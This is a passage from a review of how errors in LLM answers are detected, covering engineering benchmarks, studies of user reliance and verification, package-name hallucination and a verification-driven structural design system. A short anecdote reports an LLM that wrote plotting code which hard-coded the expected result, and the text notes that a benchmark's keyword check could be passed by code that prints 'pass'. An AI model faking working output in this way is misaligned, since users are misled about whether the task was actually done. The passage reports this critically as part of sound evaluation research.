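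Correct answers also contained errors in their working. A program that rechecks arithmetic flagged at least one step in about 14% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers. An expert reviewed 189 such flags from several models and confirmed 171. A model can write down an intermediate result incorrectly and then continue from the right value. So a contradiction in the working shows that some line is wrong, but the final answer may still be right.

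An LLM judge also checked correct answers for bad steps. Only 7 of the 15 steps it flagged in the expert study were wrong. The arithmetic program was right 90% of the time, but it can find only one kind of mistake.

### Testing finite-element code

A wrong formula can be harder to spot in a long program than in a textbook solution. FEM-Bench (Mohammadzadeh et al.) has 33 tasks on code for structural analysis. For each task, the models write a function and tests that should expose faulty versions of it.

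One function in the benchmark calculates a beam's stiffness matrix, a 12 × 12 table that relates the forces at the beam's two ends to the movements there. A beam can bend up and down or from side to side, and each direction has its own second moment of area, I_y or I_z. One deliberately faulty version of the function swaps I_y and I_z.

The faulty table makes the beam too stiff in one direction and too flexible in the other. It still looks correct because it is symmetrical, as it should be, and moving the whole beam without bending it produces no forces.

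A test in the benchmark exposes the swap by fixing one end of the beam, pushing the other end sideways and comparing the movement with a textbook formula:

δ = FL³/(3EI)

With a force F of 100 N, a length L of 2 m, a stiffness E of 2.1 × 10⁸ N/m² and I_y = 0.04 m⁴, the tip should move 0.032 mm. The faulty code uses I_z = 0.06 m⁴ instead and gives 0.021 mm.

The standard checks differ in whether they need a right answer from elsewhere:

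| Check | What the result has to match | Outside reference | Finds the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Its own mirror image | None | No |
| Equilibrium | The loads in the request | None | No |
| Mesh convergence | The program's results on finer meshes | None | No |
| Patch test | A simple deformation | Exact solution, worked out by hand | Only if it compares forces as well as shape |
| Known case | The tip movement of a simple beam | Textbook formula | Yes |

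An engineer can do the first three checks without knowing the right answer, but none of them detects the swap. In a mesh convergence study, for example, the results would converge to the wrong value. Even a comparison with the textbook formula only verifies the code, and validating it would require measurements on a real beam.

The models were worse at writing tests than at writing code. A test counted only if the correct function passed it and every known faulty version failed. GPT-5 did best, with 74% of its tests meeting that standard. When asked to calculate the load at which a frame buckles, with all the helper functions supplied, nine of the ten models wrote correct code, but none of the ten wrote a test that counted. This may also mean that the test task was partly unclear.

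The buckling task shows what the best models were missing. It requires a formula for geometric stiffness, which is the change in a member's stiffness caused by the force it already carries. The researchers supplied different amounts of help and gave three leading models five attempts at each version:

| Help supplied | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helper functions | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
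| Geometric stiffness only | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The models failed all 15 attempts to write the geometric stiffness function by itself, but they could mostly work out the rest when the prompt supplied it. This is good evidence of an extrinsic error, because adding that one piece of knowledge removed most of the failures. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues point out that textbooks give the formula in inconsistent forms, so some models may have followed a simpler version than the benchmark expects.

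### Building models that run

A program can also run perfectly and describe a building that makes no sense. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, asked models to write simulation code for 128 buildings from descriptions of their use, size and earthquake zone. Their benchmark, BMEval, counts a building as a success if at least one of five programs passes. There are three conditions:

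- The program runs to the end.
- The building's natural period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once, is within 30% of a reference value.
- The program's output says that the design meets the rules.

| Model | Runs | Period | Says it complies | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 21.3% | 48.8% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 7.0% | 17.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 59.1% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 12.2% |
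| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54.2% | 32.0% | 34.9% | 17.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced code that ran for three quarters of the buildings but met all three conditions for fewer than one in twenty, so running code is weak evidence of a sound model.

The gap is hard to interpret because the other two conditions are poor tests of physical validity. The reference period comes from empirical formulas rather than a detailed analysis. If the reference is 0.5 seconds, any period from 0.35 to 0.65 seconds passes. For a given mass, stiffness varies with the inverse square of the period, so one accepted building could be more than three times as stiff as another.

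The benchmark checks compliance by searching the output for words such as "pass" or "satisfy". A program that correctly reports an overloaded column would fail, and one that prints "pass" without checking anything could succeed. The benchmark also reads the period from the printed output. In 640 programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most common reason for failing the period check was an unknown period, so part of the gap may come from periods that were never printed rather than errors in the physics.

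The failures include both intrinsic and extrinsic signals. Among Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs that didn't run, 95.7% had an unterminated string, which is text with no closing quotation mark. This signal is intrinsic, and any Python interpreter can detect it. The programs can be hundreds of lines long, and the output probably often ended partway through a line. A wrong period is an extrinsic signal because noticing it requires the empirical formula. The most common compliance failure was excessive drift, where one storey moves too far sideways relative to the next. This signal is mixed because the limit may be in the prompt, but finding the drift requires running the simulation.

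Jiang and colleagues then trained three small models on this task and rewarded them partly for getting the period right. The share of buildings meeting all three conditions rose from under 1% to between 69% and 75%. A building that meets all three conditions also meets the one on the period, so even a reader who knows nothing about buildings can tell that the combined score can't be higher than the period score. But it is higher for all three trained models, one of which has a combined score of 69.1% and a period score of 66.7%. Either some of the figures are wrong or the researchers didn't apply the conditions as they describe them.

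### Physically impossible answers

Some results are so wrong that an engineer can reject them without knowing the right answer. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) built a check for such results into EngVQA, a benchmark for vision-language models, which read images as well as text. EngVQA has 696 problems with technical diagrams, from subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.

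The models answer in eight labelled stages, including assumptions, choice of equations and algebra. An LLM judge grades each stage out of 10 and deducts 2 to 10 points per error. A separate sanity check then covers the whole solution for temperatures below absolute zero, invalid units, violated conservation laws and results that contradict each other.

The sanity check mixes intrinsic and extrinsic signals. Two results that contradict each other are an intrinsic signal, while a temperature below absolute zero is an extrinsic one unless the problem states that such temperatures are impossible.

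Failing the sanity check lowers a solution's total score by only 10%, for example from 8 points to 7.2. A physically impossible result also lowers the grade for the final answer, but it is still only one fault among several in the combined score. That may be fair when grading a student, but someone who wants to use the answer should reject it if it is physically impossible.

Many serious errors produce results that are possible but wrong. In one example, a wrong assumption about a fluid leads the model to choose the wrong equation. The mathematics that follows is coherent, so checking only the algebra would not reveal the error.

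Wasiq and colleagues also gave the same judge the correct solution and asked it to grade all eight stages at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 this way, but below 4 in every subject when the judge graded each stage separately.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring formula, which lowers a stage's grade if the stages it depends on went badly. If the stages formed a simple chain and each deserved an 8, the formula would lower the average to 4.2. Still, the staged scores differed from those of human graders by only 0.67 points on average, so the score from the single overall reading was probably far too high.

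### Do slips disappear first?

On the same EngTrace problems, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 98.7% of the time and the weaker gpt-oss-20b 80.8%. If each wrong answer is given the category most experts chose for it, calculation slips made up 12 of Claude Sonnet 5's 17 real errors and 18 of gpt-oss-20b's 36. The stronger model's errors were therefore more often intrinsic.

Scaling these samples up to all of the two models' wrong answers gives rough totals. In 2,250 problems, gpt-oss-20b made about 150 calculation slips and about 150 other errors, while Claude Sonnet 5 made about 13 slips and 5 other errors. Slips became much rarer, but wrong formulas, bad assumptions and inventions fell by a larger proportion. The numbers for Claude Sonnet 5 are small, and some of its slips may be the last-digit errors that the strict rule counts.

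The FEM-Bench results suggest the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 26 of the 33 tasks in a single run, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro solved 29. The four tasks that Gemini 3 Pro failed all involve geometric stiffness. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found that indexing errors, incomplete routines and similar slips came mostly from the weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, assigned a value to the same variable more than 80 times, trying different formulas, and never finished the function. The researchers don't count the errors of each type, though, so their account of how errors change in stronger models is qualitative.

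The two results are consistent if a model's errors depend on how well it has learned the field. Textbook formulas for pipes and beams appear in many documents, so a strong model knows nearly all of them and gets little wrong except the arithmetic. Few documents contain the full formula for geometric stiffness, and more careful reasoning doesn't easily make up for not knowing it. On this view, a strong model's errors should be mostly extrinsic in specialised work and mostly intrinsic in routine work. Two benchmarks are not much evidence for such a general rule, but the rule would also explain why the governing equations helped only the weakest model in EngTrace.

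The other benchmarks can't settle whether newer models make different kinds of errors. EngDesign has error labels for only three models, all released within two months of each other in 2025. In BMEval, Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced running code less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash but met all three conditions more often. This apparent shift away from code that runs but is wrong may have little to do with model age, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a large model and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small, fast one.

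In the 2025 version of Gull and colleagues' benchmark, 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's genuine errors were conceptual and only 14% were calculation errors. It would be misleading to compare these figures with the 2026 version's and conclude that slips have since replaced conceptual errors, because the problems or the scoring must have changed a great deal. GPT-5 scored only 60% on the 2025 version, whereas gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model from the same month, scored 81% on the 2026 version.

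The method of assigning error categories also changed. In 2025, GPT-4o assigned them without any check by human experts. It looked at individual steps that didn't match the reference solution and judged 74% of them to be valid alternatives. In 2026, human experts assigned the categories after reading complete wrong answers. An LLM judge may call a step "conceptual" where an engineer would see a slip, and nobody has compared the two by having both label the same answers.

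### Problems with everything filled in

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score, which limits the errors that can occur. Every EngDesign task needs a working test program and at least one design known to pass. Such a benchmark can't include a client who hasn't decided whether cost matters more than weight, or a part that meets every numerical requirement but that no workshop can make.

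The designers also deliberately remove gaps from the tasks. Guo and colleagues had an LLM check whether each draft task contained enough information, then worked with the contributor to add anything missing. This is sensible, since a model shouldn't lose points for failing to guess. But it turns unstated requirements, which would give extrinsic signals, into stated ones that a reader can compare with the answer.

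The 2025 version of Gull and colleagues' benchmark also discards physically unreasonable problems. For example, its program makes sure that the stress in a part stays below the level at which the metal permanently deforms. The benchmark therefore never penalizes a model for always assuming elastic behaviour. On a real job, the load may be too high for that assumption, and the person asking may not mention it.

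These choices probably make extrinsic errors look rarer than they are in practice. In the beam example, a benchmark designer would notice that the request gave no deflection limit and add the 24 mm. A model that would otherwise have wrongly used L/200 would then take the correct limit from the prompt, so its score would not reflect the error it would have made without it.

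## How people notice unreliable answers

A benchmark checks every answer against a reference or a test. LLM users often have neither, so they have to judge from the answer itself whether to trust it or check it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person got three questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could ask ChatGPT anything and follow its links, but couldn't search the web themselves.

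ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in 9 of those the participant gave the same wrong answer. Participants' confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 on a 1-to-7 scale. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, and changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

Some participants noticed contradictions. One of ChatGPT's responses listed Paris as having hosted the Games more often than Tokyo, but also gave a total of two for each city. In another conversation, ChatGPT gave 2008 and later 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, and the participant kept asking until they got the right answer.

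Another question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and nothing in the question or the answer contradicted it. The participant accepted the result at first and found the mistake only after checking sources.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, publishing their plan before they collected the data. They used yes-or-no and either-or questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant saw eight prepared responses, half of them wrong, from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

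| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

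Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation raised people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. For right answers without sources, it multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8. Adding sources to an answer without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points. It also raised agreement with right answers by 6 points, but the researchers don't list that rise among their statistically significant effects. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, agreement was almost as high as for the answer alone.

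Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered links. Participants were no more likely to click when Theta was wrong than when it was right, so they had little sense of which answers needed checking.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real and mostly accurate, but 63% of the people who opened one still went along with the wrong answer.

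### When the explanation contradicts itself

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. In another, Theta answered that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third was about egg-laying mammals.

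People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation and an average of about 73% for wrong answers with no explanation. A contradiction therefore seems to have removed the extra trust that an explanation normally adds, without making people much more suspicious than they were of answers with no explanation.

The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions appeared in the answers to three particular questions, and people may have doubted those wrong answers even without them. A cleaner test would show one group the Brazil explanation unchanged and another group the same text with false population figures that fit the answer.

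About 70% of people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, although the texts were under 180 words long and required no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues had expected most people to notice the problem. In all three cases, the explanation gave enough detail to work out the right answer. Some readers may have noticed the conflict and assumed the details were wrong, but many probably didn't compare them with the answer at all.

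### Contradictions in professional work

People overlook contradictions even when they have a reason to look for them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight data analyses by an LLM, described in plain English. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers received a bonus.

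One request was for the increase in sales if a company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the LLM tested only $1,000. The mismatch is an intrinsic signal because the request gave a range and the answer covered only one price in it. Only five of the ten people noticed it.

They also missed errors in their own field. When the LLM explained sudden peaks in television sales without considering holidays, most of them didn't object. Virk and Liu found that people flagged incorrect statements more often than omissions. Nobody pointed out, for example, that the LLM had left out the delayed effect of advertising when choosing factors to predict sales.

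In a second survey, Virk and Liu broke new responses into clearly separated steps, and eight of nine people noticed the untested prices. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The groups are too small to be sure of either effect, but the extra technical text may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

Engineering students had similar trouble with a harder problem. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes an assessment in which 30 students in a power engineering course looked for three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. The task was to cancel as much of a load's reactive power as possible with an inductor and a capacitor that could be switched in and out. Reactive power flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work, and in this problem it varied from −36 to 60 units.

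ChatGPT's design cancelled the reactive power exactly at the two ends of the range, leaving up to 48 units in the middle. A better design cancels it exactly at −12 and 36, leaving at most 24 units anywhere. ChatGPT also gave the largest remainder as 60 or 96 units, although its own formulas and switching rule gave 48. Finally, it claimed that nobody could do better with a single fixed capacitor, even though the request was for a switched one.

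All three signals are intrinsic because a competent reader can find them from the request and the solution. About two thirds of the students missed at least one, and about a quarter missed all three. Recalculation doesn't expose an error if the person recalculating repeats it. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong design, and then didn't know how to proceed.

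### Documents that read like an expert's

An error is harder to notice in a document that sounds professional. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs write parts of the planning documents for an unmanned military ground vehicle. They compared the results with documents written for a training course by a team of systems engineers, who work out what a complex product has to do and how its parts will fit together.

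The best set of LLM texts scored 0.99 on an automatic measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. The same model had scored 0.0003 with less specific prompts. Telling the model how long each passage should be raised the score most, so a score near 1 mainly shows that the texts had a similar length and style.

When the researchers read the best-scoring set closely, they found three recurring faults.

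The LLM set detailed requirements too early, in a document that was supposed to describe what the users need and leave such requirements for later. For the environmental section, the engineers wrote that the vehicle must comply with environmental regulations and treaties, while the LLM wrote that it must work from −20 to +60°C and withstand sandstorms. This is an extrinsic signal, because nothing in the request excludes a temperature range, so a reader has to know what belongs in this kind of document. Deciding how much detail is too much still takes some judgement, because the prompt specified only an "environmental" attribute and the engineers set numerical limits in other sections of their own document.

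**Unsupported estimates.** The LLM set the maximum cost of one vehicle at $383 million, while the engineers had set it at $0.6 million. The LLM's figure is an extrinsic signal because a reader has to know roughly what military vehicles cost to see that it is absurd. An Abrams tank, for instance, costs about $15 million. But in answer to a separate prompt, the LLM put the total cost of buying and running the whole fleet at $25 million, less than a tenth of its maximum for a single vehicle. A reader can see this contradiction just by comparing the two answers.

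**Over-specification.** One prompt was for a measure of how well the vehicle protects troops. The engineers chose a probability of detecting a mine above 95%. The LLM required the vehicle to prevent and mitigate losses of soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from causes that included natural disasters and disease. A careful reader might question whether a mine-detecting vehicle can prevent losses from disease, but nothing in the request rules it out. It takes engineering experience to recognise that such a requirement can't be tested, so this signal is mostly extrinsic.

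Topcu and colleagues warn that these faults could be hard to detect, but they didn't test this on readers. The people who compared the documents also knew which texts came from an LLM, which may have made them more critical. The study used early models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so newer models may make these mistakes less often.

### Scientists reading about their own papers

The people who wrote the material are probably best placed to catch a domain error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to write questions about papers they had published. A small LLM with access to the papers answered the questions. The scientists first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again using a 34-question checklist that the researchers had based on errors found in an earlier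 round.

Without the checklist, all ten scientists found places where the LLM had misunderstood a paper, and five noted that an answer contradicted itself. One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and the LLM replied that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist objected that a diffractive optic works by diffraction, as the name suggests. The LLM's answer is fluent and consistent, so a reader who doesn't know optics would have little reason to question it.

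Only one of the ten scientists noticed invented citation details without the checklist. According to the results table, eight noticed them with the checklist, though the text lists only five. Some of these errors were easy to verify. A wrong author name, for example, contradicts the paper the LLM was given, so it is an intrinsic signal. One scientist happened to notice such an error because the name was their own.

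Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know that LLMs often invent citations, and that checking them was a burden in a two-hour session. The checklist always came second, so part of the improvement may come from reading the answers twice. But the checklist didn't lead anyone else to report a self-contradiction or a misunderstanding of a paper. It helped mainly with details the scientists hadn't thought to check.

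### What people say they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Among those who used LLMs, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they sometimes do, and 11% said they never do.

Many people decided whether to check an answer based on what was at stake. They checked material for a university essay or work, but not simple facts or everyday questions. Few of those who didn't check gave a reason, but one had thought ChatGPT was "reputable", and another assumed its information came from valid sources on Google.

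One respondent checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear". This rule makes sense if readers can spot errors from the answer alone. It fails for an extrinsic signal, such as the L/200 limit in the beam example, because readers who see nothing wrong with the answer won't check it against an outside source.

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. Of these, 31 said they verified output outside the LLM, 12 compared answers from several models, and 22 had stopped using LLMs for particular tasks. One no longer used them to find research papers because sorting out the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

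Two of the students' stories show how much noticing an unreliable answer depends on what a person knows or happens to try. An LLM advised one student to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them, but the student knew the advice was wrong. Another student used an LLM to write code for a graph and accepted it because it seemed to work. Later the student noticed that the graph stayed the same whatever data went in, because the LLM had added a function that generated the expected result. Changing the input also exposed the loan program's hard-coded time.

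All of these reports leave out errors that people never noticed. In the survey, 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. People may also exaggerate how careful they are. Ryser and colleagues found respondents who said they verified everything but also admitted to accepting the LLM's summaries uncritically. In the experiment with Theta, only 15% of participants opened a link every time they had one. The experiment was a low-stakes quiz, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 38% who said they always verify, but it gives some reason to doubt that claim.

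### Can novices spot only contradictions?

It seems natural to conclude that a novice can spot a contradiction but that only an expert can spot a broken domain constraint.

Ordinary people in the experiment with Theta trusted a wrong answer less when its explanation contradicted itself. The scientist who corrected the answer about diffractive optics and the student with the frogs both relied on knowledge an outsider would lack.

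Early-career programmers also believe that checking requires expertise. Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice*, asked 75 of them which technical skills they rely on when they use LLMs. Evaluating and verifying output came up in 27 answers, debugging in 23 and software architecture in 17. One programmer wrote that recognising invented or outdated output requires knowing the programming language and the system's architecture well. Alencar and colleagues didn't test whether the programmers who named these skills were better at finding errors.

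But the first half of the conclusion is too optimistic. Most people accepted Theta's self-contradicting answers, half of the marketing professionals missed the untested prices, and a quarter of the engineering students found none of ChatGPT's errors. Some contradictions also take training to see, so a novice can miss these intrinsic signals as easily as extrinsic ones. For example, a novice can compare 213 million with 430 million, but can't tell that a circuit leaves 48 units of reactive power when it could leave 24.

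The second half needs qualifying too. The marketing professionals knew about holidays but didn't think of them when they read the analysis. And a novice who opens a good source can find an error of fact, as the person with the Go board did. Novices mainly lack the knowledge that there is something to look up. Someone who can't design a beam can still find the right clause on deflection limits, but they won't search for it unless they know such limits exist.

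Novices may also make the same mistakes as the LLM. Topcu and colleagues compare the faults in their documents to those of an inexperienced systems engineer. An inexperienced reviewer might well accept such faults, just as the student who came up with the same circuit design as ChatGPT had no reason to reject it.

None of these studies had novices and experts judge the same flawed answers, so they can't show how large the difference between the two groups is. *VArsity* tested only students, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested only specialists, on different material. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), an experiment on whether programmers adopt JavaScript code written by AI, notes that earlier studies hadn't thoroughly examined the role of expertise. It cites older research in which programmers with more schooling and work experience understood code better. That should help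 them find errors, but understanding code is a different task from finding errors in it.

Researchers could test this directly with the beam example by giving first-year students and practising engineers either the answer that overlooks the stated 24 mm limit or the one that wrongly supplies L/200. If the usual view is right, both groups should catch the first error about equally often, and the engineers should catch the second much more often than the students. The results so far suggest that many people in both groups would miss the first error too.

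## What each kind of check costs in engineering work

Whether people check an answer depends partly on what is at stake and partly on how much trouble the check would be. In engineering, the trouble ranges from a minute with a calculator to months in a laboratory. These are rough estimates for jobs like the beam:

| Check | Example | Working time | Wait for the result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
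| Recalculation | Work out the bending moment again | Minutes | None | Some statics |
| Lookup | Find the deflection limit in the design code | Minutes | None | The code, and knowing that such limits exist |
| Execution | Run a program on cases with known answers | Minutes to hours, mostly to write the cases | Seconds | A computer |
| Simulation | Calculate how a building sways in an earthquake | Hours to days, mostly to build the model | Minutes to hours | Software, and an engineer who can judge the model |
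| Site survey | Find out what stands on the floor | Hours | Days | Access to the building |
| Physical test | Load a sample until it breaks | Hours | Days to months | A sample and a laboratory |

The delay before a test result can matter more than the labor involved. A technician can crush a concrete cylinder in minutes, but the standard strength test takes place 28 days after pouring, and by then the builders may have added more floors. A fatigue test of 10 million load cycles takes almost six days at 20 cycles per second.

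Recalculation is the only consistency check in the table, and for the beam it is also one of the fastest checks. But consistency checks can be very slow. If a model derives the stiffness of an unusual joint in 200 lines of algebra and a reader needs five minutes per line, the check takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, even though the reader consults only the derivation. Some outside checks take only seconds.

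### Looking up a package name

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. LLMs that write code sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices such a name can register it, and anyone who then follows the LLM's suggestion installs the attacker's code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often LLMs invent package names when writing code. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

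In April 2026, Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names. So the commercial models had improved only a little in two years, while the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them at 4.8%.

An invented package name gives an extrinsic signal, because it looks like any other name and nothing in the request rules it out. Checking it takes one query to the registry. Churilov used a stricter check than most developers need, counting a name as missing only if two separate methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Even so, the two rounds together took about two and a half hours for 2,464 names, or less than four seconds per name.

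Even such a simple check can be done wrong. Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another. For example, "opencv-python" is imported as "cv2". Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such names as inventions and used an outdated list of packages. Fixing these and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Checking that a package exists is also not enough, since it can still be the wrong one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that looks up each name and then judges the packages that exist by features such as their number of maintainers. It raised 179 flags, mostly on code from a small open model. Half of the flags were for packages in the registry, so Raj and Sahu conclude that a lookup alone would have caught only the other half.

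That probably overstates the problem. Of the 90 flags on registered names, 54 were for six names, such as "pil" and "skimage". Programmers correctly use these names to import well-known packages that they install under other names, so much of the flagged code may have been fine.

Churilov's results are better evidence that a lookup isn't enough. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malware, which the registries later removed. Within six months, somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. Looking up one of these names in April and again in November would have given opposite results.

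People install packages with invented names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that LLMs kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some were probably automated.

Checking whether an existing package is safe requires reading its code or running it in isolation, which can take hours. A single line of LLM-written code may therefore need two outside checks, one taking seconds and the other most of a day.

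### A design system with three layers of checks

Simulation can also be quick once the tools exist. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs five types of structure: simply supported beams, cantilevers (fixed at one end only), continuous beams (which run over several supports), trusses and frames. The user describes the structure in ordinary language, and an LLM converts this into dimensions, materials and loads. A finite-element program then calculates the stresses and deflections. Luo and colleagues added a layer of checks for each place where errors can enter.

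The first layer tests the solver on ten standard problems, two for each type of structure. For simple beams, the result has to be within 1% of the textbook solution. For more complicated structures, it has to be within 2% or 3% of a separate model, usually one built in the commercial program ANSYS. One of the ten problems is a simply supported beam with a bending moment of 45 kN·m, the same as the beam in the first section. The developers rerun all ten tests whenever they change the code around the solver, because an error there, such as a wrong unit, would spoil every later design.

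In these ten tests, the continuous beams have two spans and the frames have one or two storeys, but the system also designs beams with four spans and frames with four storeys. The system could pass all ten tests and still make an error that appears only in larger structures.

The second layer checks that the LLM has built the structure the user asked for. Before each analysis, a program confirms that the structural model contains some points to calculate, at least one restraint against movement, and a load. A model that could slide or spin might still pass, because a flat structure needs at least three restraints to stay in place. The system then draws the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm it.

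This step matters because the other layers can't detect a misread request. Suppose a user asks for a beam with two spans of 6 m, and the LLM takes 6 m as the total length, making each span 3 m. For the same load and cross-section, halving the span cuts the sag to a sixteenth, so the wrong beam would easily meet the deflection limit. The user can catch the mistake by comparing the drawing with the request, which makes this a consistency check.

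The third layer compares the calculated results with limits from the design code. For a simply supported beam, the limit on sag is again L/250, so the system would reject the beam that sags by 28.1 mm, whatever limit the LLM used. This layer also checks stresses and, for trusses, whether the compression members are too slender.

| Layer | What it compares | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
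|---|---|---|---|
| Solver tests | The solver with known solutions | Wrong formulas or units in the software | Faults that appear only in larger structures |
| Model checks | The model with the request | Misread spans, supports or loads | A mistake in the request |
| Code checks | The results with the design code | Too much sag or stress | Limits that nobody programmed |

When a design breaks a limit, the system sends the LLM the size of the violation and a suggested change, then analyses the new version, for up to ten rounds. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the deflection is 21% too high, and the advice is to make the section deeper or use a higher grade of material. A higher grade would hardly help a steel beam, because common structural steels are all about equally stiff. The LLM might choose one anyway, but the next analysis would show that the beam still deflected too much.

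After the repairs, a second loop scores the design on safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the scores are too low, the LLM proposes three alternatives, and the system analyses each of them.

### How well the layers worked

Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 design problems, using DeepSeek V4 as the LLM. Without the repair loops, 56.8% of the designs met the limits, whether a single prompt or a team of five agents produced them. With the loops, 98.6% of 440 designs passed. The six failures were all frames, whose basic layout the system can't change, and each ended with a warning to the user.

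The 98.6% measures how well the loops satisfy the third layer, because the same checks guided the repairs and scored the results. A wider set of checks might give a lower figure, as it did for the buildings in *Vibe Building*. The experiment provides little evidence about the second layer, because a script confirmed every drawing automatically. Nobody knows how many misread spans a real user would catch.

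The paper also describes eight of its 12 simply supported beams as too small at the start, but its results show that all 12 met the limits without repair. This contradiction casts doubt on Luo and colleagues' estimate of how much each loop contributed, because the estimate relies on sorting the test problems by whether they needed repair. It doesn't affect the overall pass rates.

Each design took 128 seconds of computing on average, including 18 seconds for the finite-element analysis. The LLM cost less than one US cent per design. The whole process took 5 to 12 minutes, including the time the user spent answering questions and confirming the drawing. In this system, the consistency check that depends on a person may well take longer than the simulation.

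These figures don't include the work of writing the solver tests and programming the limits for each type of structure. That work makes sense for a firm that designs hundreds of ordinary beams, but probably not for a single unusual bridge.

### Why some answers need a measurement

All three layers would pass a beam designed for 10 kN/m on a floor that really carries 12 kN/m. They would also miss a theoretical flaw that the solver shares with the textbook formulas and ANSYS models it has to match.

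Aerospace engineers deal with this problem by anchoring their models. They compare a model with test data, record how closely the two agree, and state the conditions the tests covered. For example, a wing model might predict lift to within 4% of wind-tunnel measurements at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound) and at angles up to 8° to the airflow.

Suppose an engineer asks an LLM for the lift at Mach 0.75 and 5°. If the LLM uses the aerodynamic model correctly, the answer should be accurate to about 4%. The engineer can check it by recalculating the result and looking up the model's limits, without running another test. The wind-tunnel tests may have taken months, but they support every later calculation within those limits.

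Now suppose the engineer asks about Mach 0.9. The LLM can put this speed into the same formula and do the arithmetic correctly. But shock waves may form over the wing near the speed of sound and can change the lift a great deal. If the formula leaves them out, recalculation will confirm the wrong answer, and so will a second simulation that also leaves them out. The engineer needs either a different model that somebody has anchored at that speed or a new test.

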